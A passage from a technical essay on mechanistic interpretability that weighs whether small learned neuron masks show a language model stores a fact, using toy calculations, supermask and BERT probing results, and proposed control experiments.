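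With shared storage, they reason, a fact should appear in a format as soon as the model has learned both the format and the same fact in some other format:

$$E(f,t)\le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\ E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

$E(f,t)$ is the checkpoint at which the model learns fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ is the earliest checkpoint at which it learns the fact in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the checkpoint at which it learns the format.

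Of the 1,031 testable pairs of fact and format, 47.9% missed this deadline, and the rate in OLMo-3.1-32B was 50.3%. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the rates were 49.2% and 33.5%, respectively. The mask-training loss can't have produced these failures, so they are a valuable check on the claim.

However, the 25% rule makes failures likely even with shared storage. When a format has only just reached 25%, the model may still fail on three quarters of the facts in it. Any of those facts that it already knows in another format then count as evidence against shared storage, even if the model is just bad at the new format. Questions that ask for the wrong option, for example, took 868,000 training steps to reach 25%, while open questions took 85,000.

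Formats also differ in how much knowledge they require. Of the facts learned in a format where the model chooses or verifies an answer, 3% to 42% appeared on time in other formats, excluding true-or-false questions. The range was 40% to 90% for facts learned in a format where the model generates the answer. A single store that grows stronger during training could produce this difference, because a weak memory may be enough to choose among four options but not to generate the answer. Elhelo and colleagues likewise suggest that choosing requires less knowledge than generating. The facts that a model could generate but not recognize are more informative, because this explanation does not account for them.

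They also tested whether the log-probability of the right answer is the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. They rejected this hypothesis at every checkpoint. In the final model, the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variance, and the fact alone explained 35%.

But shared storage doesn't have to be additive. Suppose the network stores a single strength $s$ for each fact, and the probability of a right answer is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(s)$ for multiple choice and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(s-3)$ for an open question. Raising $s$ from 0 to 4 roughly doubles the first probability and multiplies the second by about 15. An additive model would require both to grow by the same factor. The training evidence shows that what a model can answer depends on how the question is posed, but it doesn't establish separate storage.

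### Reasoning around the mask

Elhelo and colleagues also checked whether a model can recover a masked fact by reasoning before it answers. They trained the masks on direct answers only. They then kept the selected units at zero while the model wrote up to 200 tokens of reasoning, and scored the answer that followed. The table shows how much accuracy Gemma-2-9B lost on questions about which country a landmark is in.

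| Mask | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| For the format of the question | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| For another format, choosing the most damaging one for each fact | at most 8% | 11–31% |

The masks didn't remove all access to the fact. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that the model recovers the fact because reasoning draws on the storage for several formats. The recovery could also mean that the masks fit direct-answer prompts too closely. While reasoning, the model might write "The Louvre is in Paris, France" and copy the country from its own text. Writing that sentence is closer to completing plain text than to answering a question, and no mask targeted plain text completion.

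The larger losses from other formats' masks support the explanation that reasoning uses several formats, since those masks should then disrupt it more. But a reasoned answer also depends on many more tokens, all generated with units missing, so small disruptions have more chances to change the answer. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers during reasoning would show how much of the 11–31% loss comes from such disruptions.

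## Masks that succeed in networks that know nothing

A mask can remove an answer from a network that never stored a fact. Suppose each of 4,096 hidden units adds an independent draw from a standard normal distribution to the logit difference, which is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The total then has a standard deviation of 64. If the total is 64 on a prompt about France, the network answers "Paris" only by luck.

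The smallest mask that cancels this lead removes the units with the largest positive contributions. The units above a threshold $z$ together contribute about $4096\,\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. This equals 64 when

$$\varphi(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}}=\frac{1}{64},\qquad z\approx 2.55$$

About 0.54% of draws exceed 2.55, so 22 or 23 units are enough. Masking about half a percent of the units removes the answer, even though those units don't store anything. The other 4,074 or so still raise and lower the score as before, but their contributions add up to about zero. A second mask that shares no units with the first needs only about 27.

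Larger networks make this easier. With $k$ units, the condition is $\varphi(z)=1/\sqrt{k}$, so the share of units needed falls as $k$ grows. For the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, about 190 neurons, or 0.04%, would be enough. A small mask is therefore not evidence that the network stored a fact.

A comparison with random masks also fails to show that the network doesn't contain the fact. Removing 22 random units typically changes the difference by about 5, while removing the units chosen by the learned mask changes it by 64.

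### What control prompts change

If every prompt had its own independent draws, a mask for France would barely affect a question about Japan, but it would also fail on a paraphrase about France. In real networks, similar prompts produce similar activity. Suppose a unit's contributions have a correlation of 0.8 between questions about two different countries and 0.95 between two paraphrases about the same country. The 22-unit mask would then lower the score difference on other capitals by about 51, so a loss with control prompts would rule it out.

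The search has to look for units that contribute more to the question about France than we would predict from the control prompts. If $v$ is the share of each unit's variance that the mask can still use, the condition becomes $\varphi(z)=1/(64\sqrt{v})$.

| What the mask must achieve | $v$ | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the answer on one prompt about France | 1 | 22 |
| Also leave one other capital unchanged | 0.36 | 40 |
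| Also leave many other capitals unchanged | 0.20 | 56 |
| Also remove the answer on new paraphrases | 0.15 | 66 |

The controls triple the size of the mask to 66 units, which is still only 1.6% of the total. This mask would also pass a test of sufficiency. When placeholder letters replace "France", the part of the activity specific to France is missing, and copying the 66 values from the intact prompt adds about 64 to the score. These results require only that the network responds more similarly to two questions about France than to one about France and one about Japan. A network with random weights should do that too, because the two questions about France share a word.

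With closer controls, less of the variance is specific to France, so the mask needs more units. At 1% it needs about 350, and below about 0.15% no mask can cancel the lead. In a real network, units don't contribute independently and later layers respond to what is missing, so the exact counts don't apply there. But they show that a small mask can pass tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity even when the network doesn't store the fact.

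### Supermasks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that work in real untrained networks. They froze image classifiers at their random starting weights and looked for masks over individual weights, where 1 keeps a weight and 0 deletes it. They call a mask a supermask if it raises accuracy above chance without training the weights.

Their early supermasks used information from a trained copy of the network. Keeping only the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign gave 80% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Chance is 10% on both.

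They then learned the masks by gradient descent, without using a trained copy of the network. Each weight had a probability of staying in the network, and every run drew a new mask from these probabilities. The best variant also replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign, and scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones.

| Network | Learned mask on random weights | Best variant | Trained weights |
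|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

These are the best test results over all mask sizes, so they are slightly optimistic. But picking the best mask size would not explain 95% accuracy in a network that had never been trained on digits. The masked network's ability came entirely from optimizing which weights to delete.

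In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues extended this to ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. They gave each weight a score and kept the highest-scoring share in every layer. A straight-through gradient let deleted weights return. A random Wide ResNet-50 with 30% of its weights kept matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, a smaller standard classifier, while using fewer weights. It didn't match a trained Wide ResNet-50 with all its weights.

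Two of their other results suggest that the number of possible masks matters. When they widened a network but had the mask keep the same number of weights, accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights, where there are the most subnetworks to choose from, and lowest when it kept nearly all or nearly none.

That is somewhat reassuring about masks for facts, which probably leave more than 99% of the units alone. But changing one answer about France is a much easier task than classifying photographs, so the optimizer may need far less freedom.

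### Pruning weights and pruning neurons

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) explained why supermasks over weights exist in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They proved that for any target network of depth $l$ with bounded weights, a wide enough random network of depth $2l$ almost certainly contains a subnetwork whose output stays within any chosen error of the target's on every input of norm at most 1.

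The proof builds each target weight from random ones. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.5 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable. A random weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is close enough with a probability of 1%. With 500 random connections to choose from, the chance that none is close enough is only 0.7%. The mask keeps one that fits and deletes the rest. (The full construction uses two paths for each weight, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, because the neurons set negative numbers to zero.)

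This method needs very wide networks. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) puts the width in this proof at roughly $d^5l^2/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the size of the input and $\epsilon$ the allowed error. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) reduced this to a number of neurons per target weight that grows only logarithmically with everything except depth. So few neurons can be enough partly because several random weights can be added together, and each additional weight roughly doubles the number of possible sums.

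Masks over whole neurons are much weaker than masks over individual weights. For a network with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues proved that deleting neurons is equivalent to training a random-features model, in which the hidden neurons stay random and only the output weights are adjusted. Such a model can't efficiently reproduce even a single ReLU neuron, which sets negative inputs to zero. For inputs from a normal distribution, either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the input size. A weight mask can reproduce that neuron with a network of moderate size, at least for bounded inputs.

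This result favours unit masks, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer and functions that must be right over a whole distribution of inputs. A mask for one fact has to be right on very few inputs. For the smallest model that Elhelo and colleagues studied, the training set for a country's capital has only a little over a hundred questions, not counting versions that reorder the answer options. A random-features model with more features than prompts can usually fit any answers, because it has more adjustable numbers than equations to satisfy. Even unit masks, the weaker kind, may therefore have enough freedom to fit the training set.

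The theorem is also about random networks, and a trained language model has much richer features. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted an ImageNet classifier to new tasks just by masking its weights. A mask over a trained model can therefore produce behaviour the model didn't have, by recombining features it had learned.

Malach and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best weight mask in general. But gradient descent often finds very good masks in the experiments on digits and photographs, so masks that succeed in networks that know nothing are a practical worry.

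### Testing a mask on a reset model

If a method finds a skill equally well in a trained network and a random one, it isn't measuring what the trained network learned. Cao and colleagues built their evaluation around this idea.

Researchers usually look for linguistic knowledge in BERT by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its hidden vectors. But a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead froze BERT's weights and learned a mask that deletes some of them. The mask multiplies weights by hard concrete gates, where 1 keeps a weight and 0 deletes it. An L0 penalty on the number of weights kept stays at zero for the first quarter of training and rises during the next half.

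They tried both coarser and finer masks. BERT's encoder, the stack of layers above its word embeddings, has 72 blocks of 768 × 768 weights. One gate per block gives a mask with 72 entries. One gate per column of 768 weights, which they call masking neurons, gives 55,296 entries. One gate per weight gives about 42 million.

The three tasks were:

- part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on
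- dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between words
- named entity recognition, which picks out names of people, places and organizations

The training sets had about 12,500 to 13,900 sentences. The comparison methods were a probe with one hidden layer and fine-tuning all of BERT. Every method, including masking, also trained a task-specific output layer.

This table shows each method's scores, as percentages, on the original BERT, on a version with a randomly reset encoder, and on a version whose word embeddings were also reset. The masks cover neurons.

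| Task | Method | Original | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Named entities | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

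Cao and colleagues conclude that masks do better than the probe on the original model and worse on random ones. The results fully support the first claim, but the second holds in only three of the six comparisons: named entities with either kind of reset, and parsing with everything reset. On part-of-speech tagging, the masks did slightly better than the probe in both random models.

The gap between the original and the random model is a fairer measure, and it favours masks on every task. With everything reset, the masks lost 47 points on parsing and 57 on named entities, while the probe lost 34 and 32. On part-of-speech tagging the two methods nearly tied, at 22 and 21 points. This is good evidence that a mask over neurons can detect something the network learned in training, and isn't just learning the task by itself.

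The middle column also shows why partial resets are useful. With a random encoder, a mask still reached 87.5% on part-of-speech tagging, because the intact embeddings identify each word and most words have the same part of speech in most sentences. A researcher who had tested only the original model, where a mask reached 93.4%, might have credited the encoder with the whole score.

The size penalty can reverse the comparison, however. At the strongest penalty, the masks scored 50.7% on named entities in the original BERT and 57.6% in BERT with a reset encoder. A test at that setting alone would suggest that pretraining had made BERT worse at recognizing names. A reset test therefore needs several mask sizes.

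### Counting the bits in a mask

Cao and colleagues also measured how much information each method could add, by counting the bits needed to write down what it had learned. They counted one bit for each mask entry and between 1 and 32 bits for each of the probe's parameters, which are real numbers. At every level of complexity, the mask was more accurate than the probe, even when each probe parameter counted as only 1 bit. Masks still did well on part-of-speech tagging and parsing with only 72 bits, while the probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

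Seventy-two bits can't encode the answers to 12,500 sentences, so the accuracy must come from BERT or from the trained output layer. A mask for a single fact has far more bits than training examples, with a rough upper estimate of 31,000 bits for five paraphrases of the target question. The success of subnetwork probing is therefore weak support for fact masks. It would be better support if the masks for facts were much coarser, or if one mask had to work for many facts at once, as in RAVEL.

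The positions of the surviving weights also differed between the original BERT and the one with a reset encoder. In the original, masks for part-of-speech tagging kept weights in lower layers than masks for parsing, and masks for named entities kept weights in higher layers than both. With the reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers. So a trained and a random model can be compared by where their masks keep weights, as well as by the masks' accuracy. If masks for facts clustered in the middle layers of both models, the clustering would come from the architecture or the loss and not from the facts.

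### Neurons that beat random neurons but carry no fact

A trained language model can produce a similar false alarm. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied ten questions about capitals in Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model. Each question had two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons by ranking their effects rather than by training a mask.

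Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons from the same layers changed almost nothing. On ten new questions, setting the neurons chosen on these questions to zero cut the preference by 24%. By the usual standards, they looked like neurons that help recall capitals.

But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with values from other questions about capitals, the preference changed by at most 1%. The neurons had almost the same values on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from the average of 0.12. The model needed that constant signal to choose an option, but the signal wasn't specific to France.

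A mask trained with a specificity term would probably have avoided these neurons, because zeroing them affects all capitals. Even so, swapping in values from other questions revealed a shared signal that the random control had not.

The same study had a more positive result with two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the question about the main character made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Similar changes occurred in 28 of 32 cases, and never with random neurons. The chosen neurons had much weaker effects on other questions, so, unlike the neurons for capitals, they were specific to their own question. Copying values from an unrelated question also reduced the preference for the right answer by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect was disruption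 rather than the transfer of "Simba".

### Controls for a fact mask

There is little direct evidence about masks for single facts. Supermasks turned untrained image networks into good classifiers, the reset tests on BERT concerned grammar and names, and Yavuz didn't train masks. But most of the missing controls only require running the same search again.

A fully random language model is a poor place to start because it has no fact to remove. It spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, so "Paris" already has a probability near zero, and the necessity term of Elhelo and colleagues would be almost satisfied before any intervention. The search needs a behaviour to remove or a target to reach.

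One test is to ask a trained model for the capital of an invented country. If the model gives the same answer to every paraphrase, the experimenter can train a mask to remove that answer, using the usual loss and the same control facts. If this mask is as small, as specific and as reliable on new paraphrases as the one for France, then the method finds units behind a guess as easily as units behind a fact, and its success with France isn't evidence of a stored memory. If the mask for the guess needs ten times as many units, the small mask for France is much stronger evidence of one.

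Arbitrary target answers test how much new behavior the optimizer can create. A researcher could train a mask to make the model call Oslo the capital of France and change nothing else. This is harder than removing "Paris" because only one answer counts as success, so a fair comparison would use a real fact with an equally strict target. For example, an interchange intervention that copies values from a prompt about Norway should produce "Oslo", and the control would train a mask to produce "Lima" from the same values. If masks reach both targets equally easily, the result doesn't depend on what those values represent.

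**Shuffled facts** do the same for masks that cover many subjects. For a RAVEL-style mask for the continent of a city, this control shuffles the continents among the cities that supply the new values, so that the target for Tokyo becomes "Africa" and the target for Cairo becomes "Europe". No unit in the network can represent this list, so a high score on the training cities would measure how much the mask can memorize. The mask should fail on new cities because the shuffled list follows no rule, and if it succeeds, the test has a leak.

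Resetting only some of a model's weights can narrow down which part a result depends on. A researcher could reset the MLP layers, which supposedly hold the facts, and keep the embeddings and attention heads. The reset model won't be able to name the capital of France, so the researcher would use whatever answer it gives most consistently. If masks work just as well in this model as in the trained one, they don't depend on what training stored in the MLPs.

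A reset model also has unnatural activity, which could make masks fail for reasons unrelated to facts. A version of the same model saved earlier in training avoids some of this problem. One could train a mask on a version that writes fluent English but can't yet produce a given capital, and another after the model has learned it. If the second mask were much smaller, that would be good evidence that it finds something the model stored between the two versions.

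Random masks are still worth running, with many draws and as many units in each layer as the learned mask has. If they do as much damage as the learned mask, the learned units have no special role. If they do less, the learned units matter for the answer, but they could still be a lucky set, like the 22 in the opening example, or carry a constant signal, like the neurons in Qwen3-0.6B.

### Rotations, transfers and extra removals

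A randomly rotated basis tests whether individual units matter. There is no need to change the model's weights. With a random rotation $Q$, the mask can act on rotated coordinates and the result can then go back into the original ones:

$$h' = Q^\top\big[(1-m)\odot Qh + m\odot Qb\big]$$

Here 1 selects a coordinate for replacement, and $b$ is the replacement vector. If masks do equally well with and without the rotation, the original units were one of many arbitrary sets of directions, but if masks do much better in the original basis, the units themselves probably have a role. The residual stream may well fail this test because its axes are partly arbitrary. MLP neurons should have a better chance of passing.

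Sufficiency needs a harder test too. Restoring a unit's value on a damaged copy of the same prompt shows only that the value can repair that damage. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes attention heads in Llama and Mistral models that pass this test, but transferring their values to other prompts has no effect, a harmful effect or a very broad one. A fact mask can be tested similarly by copying the selected units' values from a question about France's capital into one about Japan's. If the model answers "Paris", the units carry information about France or its capital. If it still answers "Tokyo", they may only have helped process the original prompt.

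The last weakness to test for is cancellation. In the opening example, the mask works because the remaining units' contributions add up to zero, which they do only while all of those units are present. Removing a random 10% of them would typically shift the score by about 19 in either direction, so the model would return to "Paris" about half the time. If the fact had been in the 22 units and the others had contributed nothing, the same removals would leave the score at zero. In a language model, removing a tenth of the units may itself cause damage, so one would compare the shift with the effect of the same removals on unrelated facts.

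An optimizer could also search for the extra removals that best bring "Paris" back. This test is demanding, and it can be unfair. In the example, removing the 22 most negative units always restores the lead, and a strong enough search might produce "Paris" even in a model that had lost the fact. The researcher should therefore test the same removals on paraphrases the search hasn't seen, and check how easily the search can produce "Oslo" instead. If producing "Paris" takes far fewer removals than producing "Oslo", the mask had probably hidden the fact without removing it.

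These tests matter even more for masks that keep a small circuit and delete everything else. Once most of a model is gone, normalization can amplify a signal that was too weak to have much influence before, and a unit may do something it never did in the intact model. Comparing each unit's activity before and after the deletion would reveal some of these changes. Running the search on a nonsense version of the task would show how small a circuit the optimizer can find when there is nothing to explain.
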